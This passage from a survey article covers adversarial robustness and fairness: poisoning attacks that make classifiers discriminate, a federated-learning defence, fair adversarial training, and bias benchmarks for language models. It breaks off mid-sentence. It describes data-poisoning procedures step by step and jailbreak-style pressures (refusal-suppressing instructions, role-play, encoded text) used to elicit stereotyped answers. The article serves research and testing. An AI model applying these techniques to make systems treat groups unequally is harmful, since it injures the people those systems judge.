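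The experiments are better evidence than the theorems that the two kinds of robustness go together in practice. But Chai and Wang used the largest training budget at which training still worked, which ranged from 0.005 on COMPAS to 0.2 on Adult Income, so the training on COMPAS covered only tiny changes. *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy* (Chai, Jang and colleagues, 2025), the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML, also concludes that the two kinds of robustness go together. In a summary for general readers, Chai and colleagues add that methods for keeping models accurate under attack need "only minor adjustments" to help keep them fair.

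Chai and Wang's results don't necessarily contradict the evidence that robustness and fairness conflict. Their results concern how much an attack adds to the gap, while much of that evidence concerns the size of the gap before an attack. A model whose gap stays at 30 points under attack is perfectly stable, but many people who expected no attacks would prefer a less stable model whose gap rises from 2 to 40 points. Adversarial training can improve stability and still leave a larger gap on clean data. After adversarial training, for example, Rivas and Frank's logistic regression model had a smaller parity difference under attack but a larger equal opportunity difference on clean data.

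Other evidence of conflict between fairness and robustness concerns attacks on accuracy. Tran and colleagues found that networks with a fairness penalty were more vulnerable to these attacks, which fits Chai and Wang's finding that fairness methods alone don't protect a model. Ma and colleagues found that adversarial training with larger budgets widened the differences in robust accuracy between classes. Gaps could still be more stable on average, but an auditor shouldn't assume that they are more stable for every group.

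### Adding records that widen the gap

An attacker who can't change a model's inputs may be able to add records to its training data. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, give the example of online surveys, where a few people could deliberately submit false answers. Their attack works on one record at a time.

1. Pick a real record at random and reverse its label.
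2. Add it to the training data and fit the model.
3. Calculate how changing the record's attributes would change the fitted model, and therefore its treatment of the two groups on separate data.
4. Change the attributes in the direction that most favours the advantaged group, keeping each value within a permitted range.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the changes stop helping.

Step 1 reverses the label because a record that the model already classifies correctly may have no effect on the model. The gradient would then be zero, so the attack could not use it to decide how to change the record.

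On COMPAS data about more than 6,000 defendants, the attack made logistic regression models less fair, with a smaller effect on accuracy. An attack designed to lower accuracy had much less effect on fairness. Solans and colleagues also designed records against a substitute model to attack models they couldn't see. This worked, but became erratic and noticeably lowered accuracy once the added records exceeded about 20%. Records designed against logistic regression also harmed support vector machines and naive Bayes classifiers, but had less effect on decision trees and random forests.

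*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker may not need gradients. In its "anchoring" attack, the attacker copies the data of a rejected person in the advantaged group and labels the copies as deserving approval, then does the reverse for an approved person in the disadvantaged group. If the bank had trained its model on its 200 applicants and the attacker added 10% more records, 12 would be false repayers in group A and 8 would be false defaulters in group B. Each false record looks like a real applicant, so it is harder to spot, and it also affects the model's decisions about similar people.

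Their other attack uses gradients to raise the covariance between group membership and distance from the decision boundary, which in effect pushes the two groups towards opposite sides of it. The attacker can choose how much weight to give fairness and accuracy. In tests on credit, COMPAS and drug-use data, with gender as the protected attribute, this was the most effective attack on fairness. An existing attack on accuracy was very effective at lowering accuracy but again had little effect on fairness. The largest attacks Mehrabi and colleagues tested were far from small changes, because they added as many false records as there were real ones.

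Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, use naive Bayes, a classifier that combines the evidence from each attribute as if the attributes were independent, to explain how such records work. The attacker adds advantaged people who deserve approval and disadvantaged people who don't, with their other attributes chosen at random. Suppose the attacker adds 100 repayers in group A and 60 defaulters in group B to the bank's data. The odds of repayment in group A rise from 60:40 to 160:40, or 4 to 1. The odds of default in group B rise from 80:20 to 140:20, or 7 to 1. The random attributes also weaken the link between finances and repayment. Chan and Tong prove that with enough such records the classifier will approve everyone in group A and reject everyone in group B.

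The proof allows an unlimited number of added records, and even the example adds 160 to a dataset of 200. Chan and Tong's practical attack applies the same idea with fewer records. It trains a substitute model, finds real people in group A whom the model rejects or in group B whom it approves, and adds copies of their records with labels that would move the model towards complete segregation. It then chooses, from several candidate sets of records, the one that best balances widening the gap and preserving accuracy. Chan and Tong report that, across four kinds of model, the attack often caused much more unfairness than earlier attacks, with a similar or slightly larger loss of accuracy.

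Those experiments used models without fairness constraints, but fairness methods are also vulnerable. Research summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute tested attacks on three fair training algorithms, including one intended to cope with adversarial changes to the data. Changing 3.2% of a synthetic dataset was enough to make the results significantly unfair.

### A defence for models trained jointly

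Banks that can't share customer records can still train a model together. Each bank trains a copy on its own data and sends the updated parameters to a server, which averages them and returns the result. A malicious participant can train its copy to treat groups as differently as possible while keeping it about as accurate as the others. A server that screens only for inaccurate or unusual updates may not detect this.

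Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, propose giving less influence to participants whose models are less fair. Participant $k$ measures its model's equal opportunity difference, $\mathcal{F}_k$, from 0 to 1, and reports it to the server, which gives the participant the weight

$$\omega_k = \frac{\eta - \mathcal{F}_k}{\sum_j (\eta - \mathcal{F}_j)}.$$

The constant $\eta$ is slightly above 1. With $\eta = 1.01$, three participants with differences of 0.85, 0.22 and 0.18 get weights of 9.0%, 44.4% and 46.6%. Equal averaging would give each one 33.3%.

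Trivedi and colleagues prove that a participant's weight always falls as its gap widens, if the other gaps stay the same, but never reaches zero. Keeping the weight above zero matters because an unfair participant may also be the only one with data on a particular minority. The server also limits the size of each update, so that a participant with little weight can't compensate by sending a huge change. One of the researchers checked the proofs using the proof assistant Lean.

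An existing method, FairFed, instead gives less weight to participants whose gaps are far from the overall average. An attacker can exploit this by matching the average. In a simple calculation by Trivedi and colleagues, where honest participants had gaps of 0.10 and 0.85, the attacker had all the weight after four rounds. The attack was much less useful in a real training run on German credit data. The honest participants reported gaps of zero, so the attacker had to give up most of its bias to match them, and its weight rose only from 34.2% to 34.9%.

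In the main experiments, one of three participants was malicious and $\eta$ was 1.01. The table shows averages over three runs for a moderate and a strong attack.

| Data | Attack strength | Attacker's weight (equal share 33.3%) | Change in attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.5 | 22.4% | 6.3 points |
| German credit | 2 | 0.5% | 14.5 points |
| Taiwan credit | 0.5 | 19.8% | 0.5 points |
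| Taiwan credit | 2 | 4.8% | 11.1 points |
| Adult Income | 0.5 | 33.5% | 18.3 points |
| Adult Income | 2 | 18.3% | 20.1 points |

The moderate attack on the Taiwan data is the most important case, because the attacker's accuracy barely changed and the defence still cut the attacker's weight by 41%. On Adult Income, the same attack strength left the attacker with slightly more than an equal share of the weight, because the honest participants' models were already so unfair that the attacker's didn't stand out.

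Giving the attacker less weight didn't always make the honest participants' models fairer. Under the strong attack, their average equal opportunity difference on the Taiwan data was 0.41 with Fairis and 0.54 with equal weights, but on Adult Income it was 0.51 with Fairis and 0.48 with equal weights. The gaps were large even where the defence helped, and the results varied widely between runs. Trivedi and colleagues say the most important missing experiment is a comparison with FairTrade, a method that balances accuracy against fairness. In another team's test on Adult Income with one malicious participant, the disparity was 0.049 with FairTrade and 0.442 with FairFed.

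The defence also assumes that participants report their gaps honestly. An attacker willing to train a discriminatory model would presumably also be willing to falsely report a gap of zero, which would give it the maximum weight. To prevent this, the server would need proof that the sender calculated the gap correctly from its own data, which verifying the sender's identity doesn't provide. Trivedi and colleagues describe this as the method's most serious limitation and are working on ways to verify the reports.

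Accurate reports can miss discrimination. Suppose one bank has 99 creditworthy applicants from group A and one from group B, and approves them all. A second bank has one from group A and 99 from group B, and rejects them all. Each bank reports an equal opportunity difference of zero, but together they approve 99% of group A's creditworthy applicants and 1% of group B's.

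## Can one model be made both robust and fair?

Adversarial training minimizes an average loss, so it can leave a hard class or a small group worse off if the others gain more. Most attempts to combine robustness with fairness keep adversarial training but change what it minimizes. On small image benchmarks, the more successful methods have raised the robust accuracy of the worst class by 11 to 14 points with a modest drop in the average. There is much less evidence for protected groups, and the most detailed experiment narrowed one fairness gap but reversed another.

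### Why extra weight is not enough

Xu and colleagues proposed Fair Robust Learning (FRL) to remedy the class-wise disparity they had found. FRL starts from an adversarially trained network and repeats three steps.

1. Measure each class's clean error and boundary error on held-out images.
2. If either error exceeds the average by more than a tolerance, such as 5 points, raise the weight of that error for that class in the loss.
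3. Train with the new weights and return to step 1.

On CIFAR-10, reweighting raised the worst class's clean accuracy from 66.2% to 77.5%, but the worst class's boundary error fell only from 55.9% to 54.2%. To find out why, Xu and colleagues raised the weight on boundary error for one class, deer, to as much as 4.5 times that of the other classes. The boundary error for deer fell but the clean error rose, so the extra weight largely replaced one kind of error with the other.

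They then gave harder classes a larger perturbation budget during training, up to 16/255. For deer, this lowered the boundary error without raising the clean error. Ma, Wang and Liu's networks, by contrast, became less robust on deer as the training budget grew, probably because the budget grew for all ten classes. Enlarging it only for deer moves the boundary away from deer and towards neighbouring classes, but enlarging it for every class favours the easy classes again.

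With both changes, the worst class's robust accuracy under PGD rose from 17.3% to 30.5%. Average robust accuracy also rose, from 43.6% to 47.3%, while average clean accuracy fell from 84.5% to 83.0%. On SVHN, even average clean accuracy improved. However, FRL didn't meet its tolerance of 5 points on the CIFAR-10 test images, where the worst class's clean error was still 9.8 points above the average and its boundary error was 8.8 points above.

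### Setting the attack class by class

Sun and colleagues based Balance Adversarial Training (BAT) on their finding that some classes take fewer attack steps to misclassify. They stop the attack on each training image when it crosses the decision boundary, then train on the last version that the network classified correctly and the first that it misclassified. Images that cross in fewer steps are therefore changed less. Another term in the loss pushes the network's outputs on these images towards equal probabilities for all classes, to stop the network from misclassifying attacked images into the same few classes.

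Under 20 steps of PGD, robust accuracy rose from 18.8% to 29.7% for the worst class and from 47.1% to 55.5% on average. Clean accuracy improved slightly. In the same tests, FRL raised the worst class only to 19.4% or 23.8%, depending on the tolerance. Sun and colleagues objected that FRL works partly by levelling down, that is, narrowing a gap by making the better-off worse off.

*CFA* (2023) gives each class its own perturbation budget and its own balance between clean accuracy and robustness, and adjusts both during training according to how robust the class currently is. It also averages the network's parameters over training, leaving out versions that score too low on held-out images. In tests reported in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), CFA raised the worst class's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 24.4%. Average robust accuracy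 rose from 47.4% to 50.1%, and clean accuracy fell from 82.7% to 80.8%.

*DAFA* (2024) also adjusts each class's budget, along with its weight in the loss, and either change alone helped the worst class. On CIFAR-10, the full method raised the worst class's robust accuracy by more than 9 points and kept the average close to the baseline's. In the same tests, earlier remedies that helped the worst class a lot often lowered the average noticeably.

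### Training for the worst class

A more direct approach is to minimize the loss of whichever class is currently doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \max_k R_k,$$

where $R_k$ is the average loss on attacked images of class $k$. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) pursues this goal. It also reports that an ordinary network has unequal robust accuracy across classes when the tester uses smaller budgets, so that the attack doesn't succeed on every image. So adversarial training isn't the only source of the disparity, and a remedy has to do more than undo its side effects.

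Putting all the weight on one class can make training unstable. Two later methods therefore look for the most damaging class weights within a limited distance of equal weights and train the model with them.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues call their version Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning (FAAL). After each batch of attacks, it solves a small optimization problem to find the weights, which adds almost nothing to the training time. It can also repair an existing network in two passes through the data, while FRL takes 80. On a large CIFAR-10 network, two passes raised the worst class's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 24.4% to 35.7%. Average robust accuracy fell from 52.5% to 50.8%, and clean accuracy stayed at about 86%.

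Adversarial weight perturbation disturbs the network's parameters as well as the images during training. Starting from a network already trained this way, the fairness method raised robust accuracy on the worst class from 25.8% to 37.0% and lowered the average from 56.2% to 53.9%. When weight perturbation was instead added along with the fairness method, the worst class reached 36.9% and the average was unchanged. But weight perturbation makes networks more robust by itself, so that second comparison overstates what the fairness method achieves.

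Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, found a formula for the most damaging weights, so their method, CODAT, needs no separate solver. With $K$ equally common classes, the weights and the resulting training goal are

$$w_k = \frac{1}{K}\left[1 + \sqrt{\frac{\eta}{\text{Var}(R)}}\,\big(R_k - \bar R\big)\right], \qquad \min_\theta \; \bar R + \sqrt{\eta\,\text{Var}(R)}.$$

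Here $\bar R$ is the average of the class losses, $\text{Var}(R)$ is their variance, and $\eta$ limits how far the class weights can move from being equal. Suppose two classes have losses of 1 and 3, so the average is 2 and the variance is 1. With $\eta = 0.25$, the weights are 25% and 75%, and the weighted loss is 2.5. With $\eta = 0$, the method is ordinary adversarial training, and with $\eta = 1$, all the weight goes to the harder class.

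The formula can also level down, because a class whose loss is far enough below the average gets a negative weight, and training then makes the network worse on that class. With $\eta = 0.5$, this happens to any class whose loss is more than about 1.4 standard deviations below the average. Zhi and colleagues typically set $\eta$ below 1 and report that larger values often make training fail.

### One attack for every method

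Papers on these methods use different networks, attacks and starting points, so their gains are hard to compare. Zhi and colleagues retrained several of the methods on CIFAR-10 with the same small network and tested them all with AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. WAT is another method that trains for the worst class.

| Method | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, worst class | Robust accuracy, average | Robust accuracy, worst class |
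|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.8% | 65.4% | 47.0% | 18.8% |
| TRADES | 82.4% | 68.3% | 49.5% | 24.5% |
| FRL | 83.5% | 71.1% | 46.1% | 26.4% |
| BAT | 86.5% | 75.2% | 44.9% | 21.9% |
| WAT | 80.1% | 65.2% | 46.8% | 30.9% |
| CODAT | 80.6% | 66.4% | 46.6% | 32.3% |

BAT's gain for the worst class shrank from 11 points to 3, and TRADES, which has no fairness term, did better. The stronger attack is probably only part of the reason. Zhi and colleagues' retrained BAT network was probably weaker to begin with, since it averaged 48.3% even under 100 steps of PGD, well below the 55.5% that Sun and colleagues reported under 20 steps. Researchers rarely tune a competitor's method as carefully as their own, so the same caution applies to every row except the last.

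CODAT raised robust accuracy on the worst class by 13.5 points, but lowered average robust accuracy by 0.4 points and average clean accuracy by 3.2 points. If cats were the worst class both before and after, the other nine classes lost about 2 points of robust accuracy on average. This is levelling down, but the loss is small compared with the gain. CODAT's 1.4-point lead over WAT is less certain, because the margin of error for a single class is about 3 points with 1,000 test images per class.

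Results on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, are much weaker. Zhi and colleagues call CODAT's improvement to the worst class substantial, but that class's robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 1% to 2%, or one more correct image out of 100. Their summary score compares the worst class's relative gain with the relative loss in the average, so it counts this change as a doubling. CODAT therefore scores 2.81 on CIFAR-100 but only 2.03 on CIFAR-10, where the worst class improved much more. FAAL didn't raise the worst class on CIFAR-100 above 3% either.

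An experiment by Sun and colleagues suggests why reweighting can only help so much. When they removed car, frog, ship and truck from CIFAR-10 and retrained, the worst class's robust accuracy rose only from 18.8% to 19.5%. When they removed bird, cat, deer and dog instead, it rose to 50.7%. The hard classes are therefore probably hard mostly because they resemble one another, not because the easy classes take up too much of the network's capacity. Giving cats more weight can move the boundary between cats and dogs, but it doesn't make the two classes less similar.

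### Adding a limit on the parity gap

Equalizing classes doesn't equalize decisions about protected groups, for the reasons the lender's example showed. Rivas and Frank instead set a limit on the demographic parity gap between men and women during adversarial training on Adult Income. Recorded sex is not an input to the model, but the training procedure uses it to calculate the gap.

Training aims to minimize the loss on attacked records while keeping the squared gap between men's and women's average scores below a limit $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.015$, the average scores may differ by up to $\sqrt{0.015}$, or about 12 percentage points.

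1. Attack a batch of records with PGD and calculate the loss on the attacked versions.
2. Calculate the difference between men's and women's average scores in the batch, square it and subtract $\tau$. Call the result $g$. It is positive when the model breaks the limit.
3. Update the model to lower the loss plus $\lambda g + \frac{\mu}{2}\max(g, 0)^2$, where $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the strength of the pressure to comply.
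4. After each pass through the data, attack the whole training set again and recalculate $g$. Add it to $\lambda$, without letting $\lambda$ go below zero. Double $\mu$ if the model still breaks the limit and the excess hasn't fallen to a quarter of its previous size.
5. At the end, choose the version with the lowest loss on attacked validation data, among those that met the limit there.

A conventional fairness penalty has a fixed weight, so the developer finds out only after training how large a gap it leaves. In this method the developer sets a limit on the gap, and the weight adjusts. However, the limit applies to average scores, not decisions, a mismatch like the one that led Tran and colleagues to the ramp loss. With $\tau = 0.005$, for example, average scores may differ by about 7 points, while the parity gap in decisions under attack was 0.3 points for one model and 2.9 for the other.

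The table shows results under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.3 and $\tau = 0.015$. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on high earners and on everyone else, so a model that makes the same prediction for everyone scores 50%. A positive equal opportunity difference means the model correctly identifies a larger share of high-earning men than of high-earning women.

| Model | Training | Balanced accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Equal opportunity difference |
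|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Ordinary | 64.1% | 23.9 | +14.0 |
| Logistic regression | PGD | 71.9% | 19.2 | +16.1 |
| Logistic regression | PGD with limit | 67.3% | 9.2 | −2.7 |
| Small neural network | Ordinary | 62.8% | 24.2 | +6.4 |
| Small neural network | PGD | 74.2% | 18.9 | +9.9 |
| Small neural network | PGD with limit | 71.1% | 9.6 | −9.8 |

PGD training made the parity gap much more stable under attack. The attack widened the gap by 4.91 points for ordinary logistic regression and by 0.70 points after PGD training, an 85.7% reduction. For the network, the reduction was 89.5%. But the gap on clean data stayed between 18 and 19 points in both models, so PGD training mostly preserved the existing inequality. This fits Chai and Wang's evidence that robustness limits how much an attack widens a gap.

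The parity limit then halved the gap under attack, but it lowered balanced accuracy by 4.59 points for logistic regression and 3.11 for the network. Both models were still more accurate than ordinary ones under attack, but on clean data they were less accurate, by 7.3 points for logistic regression and 4.0 for the network. If an attacker altered a random share of records, that share would have to exceed about 70% for the limited logistic regression to be more accurate overall than the ordinary one, and about 32% for the network. A developer who expects few attacks would get a smaller parity gap but give up extra accuracy for robustness that is rarely needed.

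### Who pays for the smaller gap

Two models with the same parity gap can treat people very differently, because a gap can narrow when one group's rate falls or when the other's rises. In Rivas and Frank's logistic regression, the share of men labelled as high earners on clean data fell from 24.9% to 16.5%, while the share of women rose only from 6.4% to 7.3%. The drop in men's rate therefore accounted for about 90% of the narrowing, compared with 78% for the neural network.

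Whether this is harmful depends partly on whether the men who lost a positive decision deserved one. The published rates imply that about 31% of the men and 11% of the women in the data were high earners. They also imply that the limit removed about 84 positive decisions per 1,000 men, of which about 49 were correct and 35 were mistakes, and added about 10 per 1,000 women, roughly half of them correct. If the model decided who got loans, most of the change would be refusing men who would have repaid.

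The repair was mainly, but not entirely, levelling down. Balanced accuracy on clean data rose from 69.1% to 71.1% for women and fell from 73.8% to 68.5% for men. The model also correctly identified 44.8% of high-earning women, up from 40.2%, which would not have happened if it had only rejected more men. An auditor could not tell who gained and who lost from the parity gap alone, but could from each group's true-positive and false-positive rates before and after the repair.

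### When one gap closes and another reverses

Before Rivas and Frank added the limit, the logistic regression recognized 57.6% of high-earning men and 40.2% of high-earning women on clean data. With the limit, the figures were 41.8% and 44.8%, so the advantage had passed from men to women. Let $e$ be men's true-positive rate minus women's before the limit, and let $\Delta_m$ and $\Delta_w$ be the changes in the two rates. The new difference is

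$$e' = (\text{TPR}_m + \Delta_m) - (\text{TPR}_w + \Delta_w) = e + \Delta_m - \Delta_w.$$

If men had the advantage at first, it reverses exactly when $e'$ is negative, which means

$$\Delta_w - \Delta_m > e.$$

For the logistic regression, the initial difference $e$ was 17.3 points in men's favor. Women's rate rose by 4.5 points and men's fell by 15.8, a relative shift of 20.3 points, so the difference became −3.0. For the network, the relative shift was 17.4 points, about twice the initial difference, so women ended up with almost exactly the advantage that men had started with.

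Rivas and Frank note that their measured rates satisfy this condition, but the rates had to, because the condition is arithmetic. It can't be used to predict which limit will cause a reversal. Auditors can use it to calculate how much of a reversal came from a gain in one group and how much from a loss in the other.

A tight parity limit tends to cause a reversal because the shares of high earners differ between men and women. A perfect model would label 31% of men and 11% of women as high earners, a parity gap of 20 points. The identity from the opening section splits the 9.1-point gap of the parity-limited logistic regression on clean data into −0.9 points from the difference in true-positive rates, 1.6 from the difference in false-positive rates and 8.4 from the different shares of high earners. Even if men's rates had matched women's, the gap would have been 8.4 points. To get well below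 that, a model has to favour women over men with the same income or become worse at recognizing high earners in general.

Both happened as Rivas and Frank tightened the limit. These are the results under attack, with equal opportunity differences in the last two columns:

| Limit $\tau$ | Parity gap, logistic | Parity gap, network | Balanced accuracy, logistic | Balanced accuracy, network | Equal opportunity, logistic | Equal opportunity, network |
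|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 15.4 | 14.8 | 70.7% | 73.1% | +9.8 | +1.8 |
| 0.020 | 11.9 | 12.2 | 69.2% | 72.1% | +3.0 | −3.3 |
| 0.015 | 9.2 | 9.6 | 67.3% | 71.1% | −2.7 | −9.8 |
| 0.010 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 65.3% | 69.9% | −8.1 | −14.3 |
| 0.005 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 59.0% | 67.0% | −19.9 | −22.5 |

The tightest limit nearly eliminated the parity gap in the logistic regression, but the model then correctly identified high-earning women about 20 percentage points more often than high-earning men. It was also less accurate under attack than the ordinary undefended model (59.0% against 64.1%). No setting brought both fairness gaps close to zero. A lender that trusts its repayment records has reason to choose a looser limit and accept a parity gap of 12 to 15 points, while one that believes the records reflect past discrimination might accept the tightest limit's higher identification rate for high-earning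 women.

The exact crossing point is uncertain because equal opportunity varied widely between the three runs. With $\tau = 0.015$, the three logistic regressions had differences of −6.5, +3.1 and −4.8 under attack. An average near zero can come from some models that favour men and others that favour women, so the one model a company deploys may still favour either group.

Delobelle, Temple and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Adversaries*, had already found a similar conflict on Adult Income. Their method trains a network to predict income while making it hard for a second network to guess the person's sex from the first network's internal signals. It also attacks a substitute model and adds the attacked records, with their original labels, to the training data. The parity gap fell from 17.3 to 3.1 points, and women's rate of positive predictions rose from 30% to 78% of men's. But the equal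 opportunity gap rose from 9.6 to 17.9 points, and accuracy fell from 83.9% to 81.4%. The paper gives only the size of the equal opportunity gap, so it is unclear whether the original advantage among high earners grew or reversed. On COMPAS, both gaps fell below 3 points and accuracy rose, so closing one gap doesn't always widen the other.

Delobelle and colleagues used attacks to improve fairness and did not measure robust accuracy. A control experiment by Rivas and Frank shows that training on attacked records doesn't guarantee robustness. They trained a network on a fixed set of attacks made against an ordinary model, instead of attacking the network itself at each training step. Its balanced accuracy was 78.6% on clean data, but 4.5% under a new attack with a budget of 0.3.

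### What the parity experiment leaves open

The results come from one dataset, and Rivas and Frank's training attack was much weaker than their strongest test attack. A stronger training attack might make the models more robust but lower clean accuracy further, and it might also change the gaps.

Their test attack is designed to cause errors, not to widen the parity gap, so an attacker using Chai and Wang's method could probably produce larger gaps than the 9.2 and 9.6 points found with this attack.

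The most important missing comparison is with a model that has the parity limit but no adversarial training. Without it, it is unclear whether the limit reduces accuracy more or less in a robust model, or whether it would also reverse the equal opportunity gap in an ordinary one. The shares of high earners would be the same, so a reversal seems likely. Rivas and Frank also mention a comparison with a fixed fairness weight, which would show whether their adjustable weight does anything a simpler penalty could not.

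## How are language models tested for both?

The classifiers in the earlier sections choose from a fixed list of answers, and attackers fool them by slightly changing the numbers they take as input. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, read and write text, so testers need new definitions of a small change and an unfair result.

There is no agreed norm for the distance between two sentences, so testers list the changes they allow instead of setting a perturbation budget. Some changes, such as typos and paraphrases, keep the meaning. Others leave the question alone but add hostile text around it, such as an instruction not to decline. Researchers call this a jailbreak when it gets a model to break its developer's rules. Hostile text can be longer than the question, but it doesn't change what a fair answer would be. The condition from the second section still applies, with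 $S(x)$ now containing every version of the question on the tester's list.

The harm can be a stereotype, a refusal to help some users, or worse help for some users than for others. Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) tested for the last two in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*. They sent 30 requests for career advice to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, each in eight versions that differed only in the user's stated age, gender and nationality. Neither model refused anyone, but GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might", with younger men. An audit that counted only refusals would have missed this difference. However, the study is small, both models are old, and cautious advice isn't necessarily worse.

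### Typos and dialects

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues built an early joint test, HELM, in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022). They ran 30 models on 16 core tasks and, where possible, measured accuracy, robustness and fairness on the same questions.

For robustness, they made mild changes to each question, such as misspellings. For fairness, they rewrote Standard American English as African American English, or changed the race or gender of the people in the text. Both scores count the worst result over all versions of a question. For a task with a single right answer $y_i$ to each question $x_i$, that is

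$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{x' \in S(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\big[h(x') = y_i\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model gets the point only if it answers every version correctly. This differs from a search for discriminatory pairs, because a model that gives the same wrong answer to both versions has treated them alike but still loses the point.

Accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated across the 30 models. This is partly because the robustness and fairness scores, like robust accuracy, count a question as a failure if the model gets it wrong before any change. A more accurate model can therefore look fairer even if a change of dialect makes a larger share of its correct answers wrong.

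The correlation also had exceptions. On a task that asks questions about stories, the score of the third most accurate model, TNLG v2, fell from 72.6% to 38.9% after mild changes to the questions.

On two tasks, Liang and colleagues also used small edits that change the correct answer, to check that models noticed them.

HELM doesn't measure adversarial robustness, because Liang and colleagues considered it infeasible at that scale to query each model enough times to find its worst case. Rewriting one group's text also misses other ways in which groups' writing differs, so they compared accuracy between groups wherever the data came with group labels. Meta's OPT was the best of the 30 models at predicting the text of a collection of tweets, but it needed 1.506 bits per byte for White English and 2.114 for African American English. This means it typically gave the next byte a probability of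 about 35% in White English and 23% in African American English.

*CLEVA* (2023), a platform for testing Chinese language models, adopted much the same definitions of robustness and fairness.

### Scoring a stereotype

HELM's fairness score measures accuracy, not stereotypes. Many stereotype tests build on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. A typical item mentions two people from different groups and asks which one did something bad. The ambiguous version doesn't give enough information to tell, so the right answer is that nobody can know. The other version adds the missing information.

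Accuracy on ambiguous questions shows how often a model names a group without evidence. As *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), a Filipino adaptation, explains, a separate bias score measures whether its answers follow the stereotype. For ambiguous questions the score is

$$s = (1 - \text{acc})\left(\frac{2\,n_{\text{st}}}{n_{\text{st}} + n_{\text{co}}} - 1\right) = \frac{n_{\text{st}} - n_{\text{co}}}{N},$$

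where $n_{\text{st}}$ and $n_{\text{co}}$ are the numbers of answers that follow and contradict the stereotype, and $N$ is the number of questions. Suppose one model abstains on 98 of 100 questions and follows the stereotype on the other two. Another abstains on 50, follows the stereotype on 26 and contradicts it on 24. Both score 0.02, although the first is biased every time it commits itself and the second is almost evenly split.

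*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) similarly objects that the score rewards abstaining. Its audit nevertheless found substantial bias on ambiguous questions in several of the 13 model configurations. Their scores matched or exceeded those of the 2022 models in the original BBQ study, which reached 48.9 on age, where the maximum is 100. One model followed the stereotypes when it answered directly, but reasoning first hid that tendency.

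### Fair answers under pressure

*FLEX* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model that answers fairly still does so when a prompt pushes it toward a biased answer. The researchers built their benchmark in four steps.

1. Turn questions from BBQ and two other bias benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, into multiple-choice questions on which the fair answer is that there isn't enough information.
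2. Keep only the questions that GPT-3.5 answers fairly without any pressure.
3. Apply each kind of pressure to each question five times, and discard any combination in which GPT-3.5 still answers fairly at least three times.
4. Pick one of the remaining kinds of pressure for each question, balancing the three families.

One family of pressures gives the model a persona related to the question. Another adds instructions that conflict with its safety training, for example by discouraging it from refusing to answer. The third changes the question itself through typos, replaced words or paraphrases. The result is 3,145 questions, each with one kind of pressure.

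The table shows two of the seven models. The last column gives the share of fair answers that became unfair.

| Model and kind of pressure | Fair answers, original question | Fair answers, under pressure | Fair answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, persona | 83.8% | 78.3% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4o, conflicting instructions | 91.3% | 91.5% | 6.4% |
| GPT-4o, altered question | 79.3% | 65.4% | 25.5% |
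| GPT-4o, average | 84.8% | 78.4% | 14.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, persona | 68.0% | 54.6% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, conflicting instructions | 73.4% | 19.5% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, altered question | 58.3% | 35.4% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, average | 66.6% | 36.5% | 47.8% |

The second row shows why an average can mislead. GPT-4o's score hardly changed under conflicting instructions, but about 59 of every 1,000 answers went from fair to unfair and about 61 went from unfair to fair. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since Jung and colleagues ran GPT-4o with a setting that makes its answers vary. In a different test, *BiAxisBias* (2026) found that 6.3% of answers changed when the same question was repeated and 10.5% changed when it was reworded.

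Pressure also reversed the ranking of the models. On the original questions, Llama 3 8B gave the most fair answers (66.6%), followed by Mistral 7B (59.0%) and Llama 2 13B (46.5%). Under pressure, Llama 2 13B gave the most (42.0%), followed by Mistral 7B (40.5%) and Llama 3 8B (36.5%). A company that chose the model with the best ordinary bias score would have picked the one whose answers hostile users could most easily make less fair.

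Jung and colleagues used only questions that had already fooled GPT-3.5 under pressure, so these figures overstate how often pressure works on bias questions in general. But the pressure was chosen to work against GPT-3.5, and an attacker who tailored it to Llama or GPT-4o could probably make them fail more often. The tested models also date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

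It is less clear that the benchmark measures bias. Naming either group counts as unfair, so the scores don't show whether a model under pressure favours the stereotype or picks a group at random. Some of the pressure also targets abstention directly. One kind of paraphrase changes the question's meaning by asking the model to choose between the two groups, so a model that names one may simply be following instructions. A model picking at random among the three options would be fair a third of the time, so Llama 3 8B's score of 19.5% under conflicting instructions shows that it was steered away from the neutral option. Calculating BBQ's bias score before and after adding those instructions would show which group it was steered towards.

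### Seven kinds of attack

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness to Bias Elicitation in Large Language Models* (Cantini, Orsino and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes stereotypes from their opposites. Its benchmark, CLEAR-Bias, has 200 basic prompts that invite a stereotype, 20 for each of ten categories such as age, religion, or gender combined with ethnicity. Each prompt also has 21 adversarial versions, three for each of seven techniques, including translation, encoded text, role-play and instructions that discourage refusal, which brings the total to 4,400 prompts.

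Another language model, DeepSeek V3, sorts the answers into refusals, unbiased answers, stereotypes and counter-stereotypes. If $S$ and $C$ are the shares of the last two, Cantini and colleagues define

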